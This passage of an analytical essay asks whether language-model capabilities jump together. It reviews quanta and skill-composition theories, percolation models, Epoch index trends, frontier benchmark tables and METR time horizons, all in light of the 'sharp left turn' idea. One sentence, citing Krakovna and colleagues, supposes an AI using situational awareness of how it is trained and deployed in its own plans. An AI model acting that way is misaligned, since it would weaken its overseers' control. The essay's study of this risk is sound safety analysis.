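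In two of the ten training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, the loss spiked and average accuracy over four benchmarks dropped sharply. Bad luck in training can therefore affect many tasks at once. If a researcher had trained only one of these two models and compared it with a larger one that had trained normally, several abilities would have seemed to jump together because the smaller model was faulty.

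Van der Wal and colleagues report that models of all five sizes began to improve at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, which is close to when induction heads form. This apparent broad joint onset may reflect how sparsely they measured accuracy. To save computing time, they measured it at steps 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000 and then every 10,000 steps, so tasks that began to improve thousands of steps apart could have looked simultaneous. The full set of checkpoints is dense enough to separate them.

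With ten seeds of one size, the correlation between two onsets would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Pooling all 50 runs, after subtracting the average onset for each size, would lower that threshold to about 0.29, but the smaller models never learn some of the tasks, so fewer runs would be usable. The test would also need dissimilar tasks, since a correlation between two copying prompts would be weak evidence that mathematics and persuasion improve together.

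## Why jumps might coincide or spread out

Until someone compares the onsets of dissimilar tasks across seeds, theories of how models learn are the best guide to whether those onsets should move together. These theories differ mainly over what tasks have in common. If each task depends on its own skill, jumps should be spread out, but if many tasks require the same missing skill, they should jump together when the model learns it.

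### Discrete skills under a smooth loss

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that what a model knows comes in indivisible units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill such as continuing a numbered list, and at any moment the model either has it or doesn't. Models learn the most useful skills first, and usefulness falls off as a power law. If *α* is a positive constant, the *k*-th skill helps to predict a share of tokens equal to

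$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where *ζ*(*α* + 1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose each token depends on a single skill, and learning that skill always lowers the loss on its tokens by the same amount, Δ. After *n* skills, the loss still to be removed comes from the tokens that need a later skill:

$$L_n - L_\infty = \Delta\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx \frac{\Delta}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}\int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{\Delta}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

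With *α* = 1, the first skill helps with 61% of tokens and the tenth with 0.6%. About 6% of the removable loss remains after 10 skills, and 0.6% after 100. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, *n*, grows in proportion to model size, so the loss follows a power law in parameters, as Kaplan and colleagues observed. The loss appears to fall smoothly because each new skill removes only a tiny part of it.

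Real language has a much smaller *α*. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 in the Pythia models. At that value, about 30% of the removable loss would remain after a model had learned a million skills, and halving the remainder would take more than 4,000 times as many skills.

In this theory, capabilities jump at different scales, but the jumps would seem to coincide if the models tested were far apart in size. A model with ten times as many parameters as another also has ten times as many skills, so the smaller model lacks nine-tenths of them.

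The theory allows some joint jumps. Two tasks that depend on the same skill will jump together, and tasks whose skills are about equally useful for predicting text will jump at nearly the same point. But the theory assumes that the model learns a skill early if it helps with many kinds of text. Broad joint jumps should therefore happen near the start of training, as the formation of induction heads does, and later jumps should be narrower. This counts against a late leap in general ability, but a skill's usefulness for predicting text can differ from its usefulness for tasks. Checking a long argument for errors, for example, might rarely help predict the next word but still matter in law, science and programming.

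A skill can also come late because it is hard to learn. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add this to the theory. They estimate the time needed to learn skill *q* as

$$T_q \propto \frac{\kappa_q}{p_q}$$

where *p_q* is the share of examples that require the skill and *κ_q* is its difficulty given what the model has already learned. A skill that is needed ten times as often as another but is 100 times as hard will take ten times as long. So a broadly useful skill could arrive late after all, and learning one skill could suddenly make another much easier.

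### Testing the quanta model

The theory works well on artificial data built to fit it. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 tasks, some of which appeared far more often than others. Each task was to determine whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 binary digits was odd or even. The loss on each task fell abruptly, at a network size or point in training that differed between tasks, and the overall loss was close to a power law. In a similar experiment with 64 tasks, Minniti and colleagues found that the drop in average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop on a typical task. More frequent tasks were generally learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning.

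Results from language models are more mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of several Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. On some tokens the loss fell sharply at one model size, but more typically it improved at several sizes. Unlike in the artificial tasks, the losses did not divide into solved and unsolved groups. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several skills. That could be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since enough small jumps can approximate any smooth curve. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also note that the sharp drops could be noise, because they had only one seed per model size.

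Michaud and colleagues also tried to identify individual skills. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Group size fell with rank at an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the loss curve implies, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The two values agree within that margin, but if *α* were 0.24, halving the remaining loss would take about 18 times as many skills, rather than 4,000 times. The grouping method also assumes that each token depends on one skill, which conflicts with their explanation of the gradual curves.

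More recent work supports parts of the theory. Kangaslahti and colleagues found separate breakthroughs under a smooth loss, as the theory predicts, though they did not test whether the more useful skills came first. Minniti and colleagues trained a transformer to turn numerals into English number names, recovered candidate skills from its checkpoints, and rebuilt much of its behaviour from them. The transformer learned these skills in an order consistent with their account, but naming numbers is a far narrower task than modelling ordinary text.

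*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quanta argument to derive a law for training on limited text. Repeating the same text adds no new rare skills, so a larger model gains less when fresh text is scarce. A good fit to this law would be little evidence about when skills appear, because a power law does not require discrete skills. Its exponents can still distinguish between versions of the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, makes the exponents for steps and parameters equal, which seems closer to published results. The paper does not claim that this model fully describes how language models scale.

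A stronger test would be to estimate how often each of many skills helps predict the training text, use those estimates to predict the order in which the skills appear, and check that order across several training seeds. Changing how often one skill is useful in the text should then change when that skill appears, without affecting when unrelated skills do.

### Why falling loss could improve many skills at once

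Liu and colleagues point out that the quanta model usually treats skills as independent. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, start instead from the observation that understanding almost any passage takes several skills at once. One of their examples is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader has to understand pronouns, the word "because", and what councilmen and demonstrators tend to want.

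They assume that each passage requires *k* skills drawn at random from a large set, and that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands it. They also assume that the model's errors on those questions closely track its excess loss, which is the loss above the lowest any model could achieve. For example, a model that gives "councilmen" and "demonstrators" equal probability has an excess loss of about 0.69 on the question of who feared violence. Finally, they assume, based on scaling laws, that excess loss keeps falling as models grow.

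A model's competence on a skill is the share of passages requiring that skill that it handles correctly. If a passage requires *k* skills and the model gets it wrong, the error counts against all *k*, because nobody can tell which one caused it.

If each passage draws on a random mix of skills, most skills have to improve as the loss falls. Suppose every passage needs eight skills and the model gets 10% of passages wrong. If the model entirely lacked a share *u* of the skills, it would fail every passage that needed one of them, or 1 − (1 − *u*)⁸ of all passages. That share can't exceed 10%, so *u* can be at most about 1.3%, and the model must have at least partly learned nearly all the skills.

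Combinations of skills improve too. Arora and Goyal imagine joining passages in pairs and treating each joined pair as a test of *k* pairs of skills. If the model halves its error rate, a joined pair contains a mistake about as often as a single passage did before. So at half the loss, their guarantee for pairs of skills is as good as the earlier one for single skills. Training a model ten times larger on ten times as much text roughly halves the excess loss, so the guarantee extends to pairs after a tenfold increase and to sets of four after a hundredfold one. In their illustration, if a model trained on 10 billion tokens has good command of single skills, a larger model trained on 10 trillion can handle most sets of eight, including sets that never appeared together in its training text.

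Excess loss falls steadily, so the guaranteed competence on single skills and on pairs rises steadily too, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". This supports the sharp left turn's idea that capabilities generalise together, but with gradual improvement rather than a joint jump. However, the theory sets only a minimum level of competence, so real models' competence could still jump above it.

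The guarantee also weights skills by how often text requires them, so the missing 1.3% could include a very large number of rare skills, and hacking might be one of them. Arora and Goyal also allow text to fall into separate clusters, such as news and mathematics, but their theory can't predict how fast the loss falls within each. Two clusters could improve at different times while the total loss fell smoothly.

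If the theory were right and its guarantees were close to real performance, we would expect the curve for pairs of skills to look like the curve for single skills, shifted to models about ten times larger. This is hard to check on real text, because nobody has a list of the skills each passage requires, and the floor of the loss can't be calculated from the text alone. The indirect evidence is mixed. Scores on Du and colleagues' eight easier datasets improved steadily as loss fell, but Lourie and colleagues found that scores on most tasks did not follow loss in a simple way.

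### One missing skill that holds back many tasks

Neither the quanta model nor Arora and Goyal's theory makes a late, broad jump likely, but a bottleneck could produce one. Krakovna and colleagues describe a capability overhang, in which an AI improves continuously at many skills but gets little use out of them because it lacks another. They suggest the missing skill could be situational awareness. An AI that came to understand how people train and deploy it could use that knowledge in its plans, and so make better use of its existing abilities.

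Suppose ten tasks each require skill C and one other skill, and the chance of success is the product of the two skill levels. If the other skill is at 0.9 in every task and C rises from 0.1 to 0.9, all ten scores rise from 9% to 81%. The jump is less uniform when the other skills are at different levels.

| Level of the other skill | Score when C is 0.1 | Score when C is 0.9 | Level of C needed for a score of 50% |
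|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9% | 81% | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 7% | 63% | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 6% | 54% | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 45% | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 2% | 18% | Impossible |

If C leaps from 0.1 to 0.9, the first three kinds of task pass 50% together. The others pass only once their own second skill improves, so their onsets will be spread out. If C rises slowly, even the first three pass 50% at different points. A bottleneck can therefore make many tasks jump together, but it doesn't explain why there is a jump. For a jump to occur, C must improve abruptly, or the tasks must use it many times, so that a small gain multiplies as it does over the tokens of a long answer.

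Minniti and colleagues built a small version of this situation by training a network on 32 tasks, each of which combined a part of its own with a part shared with other tasks. On the task they describe, the loss dropped to a plateau when the network learned the task's own part, then dropped again when it learned the shared part. At that moment, the network should also have finished learning any other task for which it lacked only that shared part.

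But a shared skill is not always a bottleneck. In another of their experiments, some tasks could be built out of simpler ones. The network learned the simpler tasks first when both kinds were about equally common in training, but when the composite tasks were five times as common, it learned most of those first, apparently directly rather than by building on the simpler ones. A language model that sees plenty of chemistry and plenty of law might likewise learn to reason about each separately, so no single missing skill would hold back both.

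The best test for a bottleneck is to supply the missing skill and change nothing else. Baherwani and colleagues came close by copying attention patterns from a later Pythia checkpoint into an earlier one, but they tested only one simple skill. Some of Zhao and colleagues' models lacked a skill that affects many subjects, but that skill was only handling the multiple-choice format. To support the sharp left turn, an experiment would have to improve one skill in a language model and show that this sharply improved performance on unrelated tasks in different formats.

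### Tasks that need several skills at once

Even without a single shared bottleneck, a model can't do a task that combines several skills until it has learned the last of them. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied this with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Each image showed a large or small circle or triangle in red or blue. The researchers trained the model on four of the eight combinations and tested whether it could produce the other four.

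Three of those four differed in one property from something in the training images. The model began to produce blue versions of these after about 20 passes through the training data. The last, a small blue triangle, differed in two properties and appeared only after about 40 passes. Colour was the bottleneck, because the model could draw the right shape and size fairly early but tended to make things red, the most common colour, until late in training. The score multiplied the probabilities that the shape, colour and size were each correct, and rose suddenly, while an average of the three rose smoothly. The choice of metric therefore contributed to the jump, although a small red triangle is still a failure if someone asked for a blue one.

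Okawa and colleagues also give a simple formula. If a model has a chance *p* of learning each basic skill at every time step, and never forgets one, the chance that it has learned all *n* skills by step *t* is

$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With *p* = 0.1, this chance passes 50% at step 7 for one skill, 12 for two, 18 for four, 24 for eight and 30 for sixteen. Each doubling of the number of skills adds about six steps, so very complex tasks would look increasingly bunched together on the logarithmic scale researchers often use for training time.

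The formula gives an average over many runs. Within one run, learning a single skill can let the model complete many tasks at once, if that skill was the last one missing for each of them. Suppose a model learns ten basic skills one at a time, and there is a task for every pair of skills and for every set of five.

| Basic skills learned | Pairs complete (of 45) | Sets of five complete (of 252) |
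|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 6 | 15 | 6 |
| 7 | 21 | 21 |
| 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 9 | 36 | 126 |
| 10 | 45 | 252 |

The tenth skill completes half of all the tasks that need five skills, even though the model learned the basic skills at a steady pace. Staggered learning can therefore produce a broad joint jump, but only if there are few basic skills. Once a model has learned 100 of them, the newest accounts for only 5% of the five-skill tasks it can do. If language requires thousands of basic skills, as it does in both Arora and Goyal's theory and the quanta model, each new one will complete a small share of the total, and the number of tasks the model can do will grow quickly but without a single jump.

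This account predicts that tasks that share their last missing skill will cross together, and that tasks needing more skills will cross later. Okawa and colleagues partly confirmed the order on photographs of faces that varied in gender, smiling and hair colour. But one untrained combination appeared before the trained ones, which they attribute to an imbalance in the photographs. They warn against applying these results directly to large models. In language models, Liu and colleagues found that composite tasks mostly appeared no earlier than their components. This fits the predicted order, but it doesn't show that composites with the same last component appeared together.

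### Percolation

Skills may also improve together when a model discovers a general pattern in its data. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) define an ability as emergent only if several tasks improve sharply at once and the model learns some underlying structure at the same point. Every emergent ability under this definition involves something like a joint jump, but the definition doesn't establish how common such abilities are.

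Their theory borrows from percolation, the study of how scattered links join up into one large network. Suppose a model has read that a man can walk, that a man can be tall and that a lawyer can be tall. It can connect "lawyer" to "walk" through "tall" and "man", and infer that lawyers can walk without ever having read it. When the model has seen few such pairs, the links form small islands and most inferences are impossible. Past a critical number of links, the islands merge. For *E* entities and *K* properties, that number is about

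$$\sqrt{E \times K}$$

To test this, Lubana and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model on an invented language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. Each class has 162,000 possible entity-property pairs, and the formula gives a threshold of about 400 links, or 0.25% of the pairs.

The model learned in three phases. It began to write grammatical sentences after about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together. Shortly afterwards, it improved sharply at two tasks: putting scrambled sentences in order, and writing a sentence that contained given words. These tasks jumped at about the same time because both required that knowledge as well as grammar. At first, the gain was only on sentences that didn't depend on which descriptions suit which entities. The model learned to match those gradually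 in the third phase, after roughly 10,000 steps, rising from about 15% to 30–35% correct. Performance on one task can therefore improve at two different times, depending on what each sentence requires.

Percolation is meant to explain the gradual third phase. In the standard theory, the largest island grows in proportion to how far the number of links exceeds the threshold. The curve therefore has a bend, much like the one Du and colleagues found at a loss of 2.2, rather than a jump.

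Lubana and colleagues then varied the number of properties, *K*. As the theory predicts, the model began to generalise to new pairs at a point proportional to the square root of *K*. But it became able to unscramble sentences with those descriptions at a point proportional to *K*<sup>1.5</sup>, which they could not explain. With four times as many properties, the first ability appears twice as late and the second eight times as late. So two abilities that depend on the same structure can emerge further apart as the data become richer, and natural language is far richer than this artificial language.

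The theory would gain support if researchers could measure a structure directly in a language model and use it to predict when performance on several tasks will suddenly improve. The closest evidence so far is BERT's sudden gains after it developed grammatical attention patterns, but those gains were confined to language ability, and nobody predicted their timing from a percolation threshold. Lubana and colleagues suggest starting with Pythia's checkpoints. Grammar is an obvious structure to look for there, because every writing task depends on it. It is much harder to identify a structure that mathematics, hacking and persuasion would share. One candidate is the hypothesised core of general intelligence, but no one has yet defined it precisely enough to measure when a model acquires it.

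## Whether benchmarks jump together between frontier models

If a core of general intelligence formed abruptly during training, the first model to have it should score much higher than earlier models on unrelated benchmarks. That model would probably be a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time. Frontier models are the hardest to compare because their developers change many things at once and publish few details.

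### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. It puts them on one scale using the statistical model with a single ability θ.

The method relies on different models having taken some of the same tests. Suppose models A and B both took an easy test, and B and C both took a hard one. B's two scores show how much harder the second test is, so A and C can be compared even though they never took the same test. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores and left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Their program adjusted all the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. It didn't use release dates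 or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table shows some of the leading models since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scores for o1-mini, o1 and o3 come from Epoch AI's table of frontier models, and Fable 5's score of 161 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Epoch AI published GPT-6 Astra's score in September 2026, and Fable 5.2's score comes from Globaia, a website that charts the index.

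| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Between June and December of that year, the best score rose by almost 13 points. From o1 to GPT-6 Astra, it rose about half as fast, by about 14 points a year, which matches the slope of the straight line Epoch AI fitted to frontier models since September 2024.

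Fable 5.2 looks like another step. It scored 7 points more than Astra about two months later, while the trend would predict a gain of 2 or 3. But Globaia notes that Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, which can move older scores by a few points, and the two scores come from different editions. A single model's score also has considerable uncertainty. For o1-mini, the 90% interval runs from 133 to 138.

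### A faster trend without a joint jump

Ho and colleagues also tested whether progress had accelerated. On their original scale, where GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1 scores 2.28, the frontier rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. The later rate is 1.95 times the earlier one, just under the doubling they required to count as an acceleration. The test isn't very reliable, because when they ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, they detected one 38% of the time on average.

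Epoch AI describes the change differently, as 14 points a year for the best reasoning models against 6 for models without reasoning. Either way, progress sped up in 2024, but a faster trend is not a joint jump. If ability rises at a steady rate *v*, two benchmarks with difficulties *b*₁ and *b*₂ pass 50% at times that differ by

$$t_2 - t_1 = \frac{b_2-b_1}{v}$$

If two benchmarks differ in difficulty by half a unit, the gap between their improvements is 17 months at the old rate and just under 9 months at the new one. Every benchmark improves sooner at the new rate, but they still improve one after another.

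The step around o1 is a better candidate for a joint jump, because ability itself rose unusually far in a few months. The rise probably had little to do with pre-training scale. GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model without the reasoning training, scored 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale, below o1-mini's 2.16. The index also doesn't measure how many kinds of task improved. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably favour mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would double its weight. A jump in mathematics alone could therefore raise the index noticeably.

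Epoch AI has since tested for acceleration in four metrics, which is better than relying on one. But at least two of the other three are narrow, because one combines mathematics benchmarks and another measures mainly software tasks. Agreement among the metrics would be little evidence of acceleration in law or biology. We have to look at separate benchmarks to see how broad a leap was.

### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

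OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for both the model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on most of about 40 tests. The table includes some of the largest and smallest gains. The last column uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because a 5-point gain is much harder at 90% than at 50%.

| Benchmark | What it covers | Sol | Astra | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
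| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar interactive puzzles | 7.8% | 62.7% | 20 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | Research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 8.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific work at a command line | 22.4% | 64.6% | 6.3 |
| SRE-Bench | Working out what compiled software does | 55.9% | 88.0% | 5.8 |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% | 3.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 37.3% | 57.9% | 2.3 |
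| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 94.6% | 96.0% | 1.4 |
| GeneBench Pro | Genetics | 32.3% | 37.1% | 1.2 |
| BrowseComp | Finding information online | 90.4% | 91.5% | 1.1 |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% | 1.0 |

All the figures are OpenAI's except Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, which comes from the ARC Prize Foundation. OpenAI reports 99.9% on that benchmark, but it ran Astra with its own harness, the software that connects a model to a test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the fairer figure to compare with Sol's.

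Scores jumped together on several quite different benchmarks, including tests of puzzles, reverse engineering and scientific computing. But the eleven benchmarks didn't all pass the 50% threshold with the same model. Six had passed it by Sol, ARC-AGI-3 and the two Terminal-Bench tests passed it between Sol and Astra, and AutomationBench and GeneBench Pro still hadn't passed it by Astra.

A leap in one general ability doesn't explain the pattern well either. In the single-ability model, the odds of success are

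$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{a(\theta-b)}$$

so a rise of Δθ multiplies them by *e*<sup>*a*Δθ</sup>, however hard the benchmark is. Only the steepness *a* can make the multiplier differ between benchmarks. To fit the table, Terminal-Bench Science would have to be almost nine times as steep as GeneBench Pro. It's more likely that Astra improved at some skills and hardly at others.

Those skills are hard to name. Most of the large gains came on tasks where the model acts over many steps, but OSWorld and BrowseComp also involve many steps, and the gains there were small. Astra's strengths also did not extend to everything difficult. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, a set of very hard questions from many fields, it scored 57.2%, while three Claude models that were already available scored 63.6% to 65.0%. OpenAI lists no score for Sol on that benchmark.

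Most of the rise in FrontierMath scores had come earlier. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored under 10% on Tier 4, GPT-5.5 about 75% and Fable 5 88%, all with Epoch AI's standard harness. (The Opus 4.5 score may come from an older version of the problems, which Epoch AI corrected in June 2026.) Mathematics scores therefore rose sharply while ARC-AGI-3 scores were still very low. The corrected tier has only 43 problems, so Astra's gain over Sol is about six problems.

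Gains were also uneven in independent tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own benchmarks, measured how often models give a false answer to questions they can't answer correctly. That rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra, but the share of correct answers rose only modestly. On long knowledge-work assignments, Astra's analysis was better than Sol's, but its presentation was worse.

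### From Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2

The newest large step is in Anthropic's models. *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 did better than Fable 5.1 on all 14 benchmarks compared. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 between the two, which gives a rare chance to see whether the gains arrived together.

| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | Share of the gain Opus 5.5 already had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
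| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 32.4% | 45.5% | 49.1% | 78% |
| Chartography (reading charts) | 44.8% | 64.4% | 73.4% | 69% |
| OSWorld 2.1 (operating a computer) | 83.5% | 87.2% | 89.3% | 64% |
| AutomationBench | 31.4% | 42.5% | 51.4% | 56% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 56.3% | 62.3% | 69.9% | 44% |
| RoboDojo (controlling a simulated robot) | 27.6% | 39.4% | 64.9% | 32% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 52.6% | 58.7% | 74.6% | 28% |
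| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 65.6% | 67.7% | 74.2% | 24% |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance jobs) | 17.9% | 21.3% | 41.3% | 15% |

These gains look like a joint jump only if Opus 5.5 is left out. Some had mostly arrived by September, and others came almost entirely in November. If a single ability had risen in two steps, Opus 5.5 would have reached the same share of every gain, measured in log-odds. Instead, it reached 79% of the gain on FrontierCode and 18% of the gain on the Remote Labor Index. Opus 5.5 is from a different product line, not an earlier checkpoint of Fable 5.2, so we can't tell exactly when each gain began, but the comparison shows that a gap between releases can make separate gains look simultaneous.

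Some of the gains also reflect Anthropic catching up with competitors. On Chartography, Fable 5.2 improved on its predecessor by almost 29 points but beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by less than one. On AutomationBench, Gemini was still ahead.

RoboDojo and the Remote Labor Index are better evidence of a joint jump, because controlling a robot and completing freelance jobs have little in common. Fable 5.2 beat the best earlier model in Anthropic's table by at least 20 points on both. Anthropic also says, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that the model improved on robotics tasks it had never explicitly trained on. That would be an example of capabilities generalising, but Anthropic ran RoboDojo itself, and the model may have trained on related tasks.

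Progress in biology research was less even. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's report on an exercise where expert teams used Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable with fewer restrictions. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to match their results without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how novel its ideas were. Mowshowitz calls the improvement modest.

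*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, though two had the highest scores on its index.

The next OpenAI release made smaller, more even gains. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments, and by 6.2 points on an internal test of longer projects, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

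### Time horizons in different domains

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long human professionals take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the horizon on software and research tasks had doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024.

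The study extended the method to other domains. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that these domains show similar exponential trends but at different levels. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

If time horizons in two domains grow at the same rate from different levels, they reach any given length at different times. Suppose the horizon in one domain is 100 times as long as in another and both double every seven months. The second domain is then 6.6 doublings behind and will reach any given horizon nearly four years after the first. If both double every four months, the delay is a little over two years. This pattern fits the version of the sharp left turn in which capabilities generalise together but gradually, and it counts against a joint jump.

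The measurements are too imprecise to rule out small joint jumps. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but METR still sees little point in asking whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another.

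### Two readings of Claude Mythos Preview

In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, compared with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Many people took the result as a sign of a sudden, general leap, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph. If a model can do most of the tasks, its true horizon could be much longer than they can measure.

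The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He pointed out that the graph covers only software development and counts 50% success as enough, and that the 80% version leaves plenty of room for improvement. He also cited a graph by the writer Ramez Naam that showed Mythos close to the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers many more kinds of task. He suspected that much of the recent progress came from tools such as code interpreters, which work best in coding and mathematics because software can check the answers.

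Marcus has the better argument against a joint jump. If one broad ability had jumped, the index should have jumped too. We would expect a large gain in software and an ordinary rise in the index if only one domain had jumped. But his argument doesn't show that the software gain was small, and METR's data can't show whether it was, because the 16-hour figure is a lower bound.

Marcus also predicted that Mythos Preview would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index. He was probably right, since a later model, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%. But Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% about six months after he wrote. A model can be on trend overall but weak at a kind of work that its successors soon do much better.

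### Why releases are hard to compare

*Understanding AI Benchmarks* describes a score as the result of the model, its settings, the harness and the scoring method. Companies often change several of these between releases. Between Sol and Astra, for example, the AutomationBench score rose from 18.1% to 41.4% in OpenAI's figures, tripling the odds of success, but from 60% to 69% on Artificial Analysis's version, which raised the odds by about half. Even on the same version of Terminal-Bench Science, Astra's score is 64.6% in OpenAI's table and 68.1% in Anthropic's.

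The choice of benchmarks matters as much. Astra scored 0.3 points higher than Sol on the version of Artificial Analysis's combined index that OpenAI quotes. Artificial Analysis's *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol* gives a gap of 6 points. Developers also choose which results to publish. The charts for five benchmarks near the top of OpenAI's announcement all show gains of more than 14 points, and a reader who saw only those would think Astra had made large gains on everything.

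A model's score also depends on inference compute, the computation it uses to answer. The Decoder reports that when the company Vals.ai tested Claude Opus 5 on a programming benchmark at five levels of effort, the model scored 76.7% at the lowest level, 89.8% at the middle one, and slightly less than that at the two highest. Changing the effort level can therefore raise the same model's score on this benchmark by 13 points.

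*Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) notes that Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index while producing almost four times the median number of tokens and taking 45 minutes per task on average. More time to work could raise scores on many long tasks at once, including freelance jobs. Users would be able to get more done across those tasks, but the joint jump would come at least partly from spending more tokens and time on each answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) shows that scores can also rise without extra spending, since GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

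Developers also add data and reinforcement learning aimed at particular skills. OpenAI says it gave Astra targeted training for professional environments, which may explain some of its gain on business workflows. Outsiders rarely know enough about this training to tell whether several skills improved together only because the developer worked on all of them.

Safety restrictions can also make the results harder to interpret. Fable models pass some questions about biology and cybersecurity to a less capable model. This happened on about 8% of tasks when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. A change in the restrictions could therefore move scores in both fields together.

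Benchmarks that are close to their ceiling can hide a joint jump. Sol already had 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, so any further improvement could have added only about 5 points. The ceiling can also be well below 100%, because some questions have faulty answers or tests. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark in OpenAI's table, six models from three companies all scored between 67% and 75%. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored only 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Astra scored 57.9%. DeepSWE probably no longer distinguishes between strong models, so its flat scores are not good evidence that programming ability failed to improve. GeneBench Pro and AutomationBench are more informative, because the best scores on them are still far from any likely ceiling.
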